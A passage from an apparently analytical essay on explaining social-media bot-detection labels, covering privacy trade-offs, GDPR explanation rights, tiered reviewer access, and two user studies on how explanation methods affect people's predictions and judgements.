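Some reasons are also easier to keep secret than others. An operator with many accounts can buy badges for half of them and compare how many in each half get suspended, so hiding the badge's importance only delays its discovery. It is harder for an operator to learn which of its accounts the detector already considers bot-like. Telling the operator that B and C are the problem would save it a lot of work, because it could retire those two accounts and keep A. Naming neighbours therefore reduces both privacy and security, while a description of the group gives an honest owner most of the benefit.

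Keeping all the reasons for a bot label secret harms honest users more than experienced bot operators, who can find many of the reasons by trial and error. Someone who loses their only account cannot test which change would have helped.

The aggregated explanations that Ng and colleagues propose could still be too general for the owner. A's owner could read that "accounts that bots follow are often bots" without learning that this pattern decided A's label. Where the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, such a statement would probably not be enough, because the owner must be able to understand which of their own data the company used.

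A platform can reduce the conflict by giving different people different amounts of detail. The owner would get the main types of reasons for the label, and the staff member reviewing the complaint would see the full explanatory subgraph with signed contributions. A court or data protection authority could examine the detector and the neighbours' data. The EU ruling on credit scores already divides access in this way for trade secrets and other people's data. This arrangement protects the owner only if the reviewer is free to overturn the label and does not simply repeat the detector's reasons.

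### Whether explanations help the people who read them

Two user studies on related tasks suggest that people are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) asked 36 students with a background in computer science to predict whether a detector would label a text as written by a person or by a machine, regardless of who wrote it. The students studied some of the detector's decisions and predicted its labels for other texts. They then saw explanations of the decisions they had studied and predicted the labels for the same texts again.

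Each student saw one of three explanation methods. LIME listed the ten most influential words, SHAP scored every word, and Anchor gave an if-then rule, such as "if the text contains this word, the detector will usually label it 'machine'". The table shows the share of predictions that were correct and the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how clearly the explanation showed why the detector made its decision.

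| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

Students liked LIME best, but it was the only method that made them significantly worse at predicting the detector's decisions. The small gains with SHAP and Anchor could be due to chance. In a separate test, LIME also did no better than random scores at identifying the sentences the detector should have relied on. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users.

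The length of the explanations may account for part of the difference, since LIME's list was much shorter than SHAP's. The study also had no group that made the second set of predictions without explanations, so practice may have hidden some of the harm or produced some of the gain. But the gap between how useful LIME seemed and how it affected predictions is large enough to matter for a platform. A platform that asked flagged users whether a notice was helpful would not learn whether they had understood it.

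Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, compared content explanations, which described a claim's wording, with social explanations, which described its context, such as who had made it and how it had spread. These are similar to explanations of a bot label based on the account's own features and on its links, respectively. In the first experiment, 213 people judged whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true. Some saw no explanation, some saw one kind, and some saw both, which either agreed or contradicted each other.

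| Explanation | Correct judgements | Perceived usefulness (1–7) | Felt understanding of the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – | – |
| Content | 73.1% | 4.39 | 4.00 |
| Social | 70.6% | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 | 4.66 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 | 3.67 |

Content and social explanations improved judgements by similar amounts, but people felt they understood the AI less well after a social explanation. This is a concern for graph-based detectors, because the most faithful explanation of their decisions is often social. Conflicting content and social explanations did not improve judgements significantly more than no explanation, yet people rated them more useful than either kind alone.

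A second experiment with 231 people added political claims and showed the two explanations one after the other. When a social explanation contradicted an earlier content explanation, accuracy was 32% for COVID-19 claims and 29% for political ones, compared with 48% and 56% for people who saw no explanation. Faced with the conflict, some participants looked for more evidence, and others held on to what they already believed.

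A reviewer may face the same conflict with A, if A's posts look human while its followers look automated. Listing both facts without saying how much each one counted could leave the reviewer no better off, or worse. To avoid this, the notice for A states which reason was decisive. But the results do not justify hiding the conflict, because a reviewer who sees only the reasons that agree would also be more confident when the detector is wrong.

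Both studies tested people judging someone else's text or claim, so they are more relevant to moderators than to account owners. A's owner already knows whether a person runs the account. A test with owners would compare a notice like the one above with a generic one. It would measure whether owners could correctly say what decided the label, and whether wrongly flagged people won more of their appeals without bot operators also winning more of theirs.
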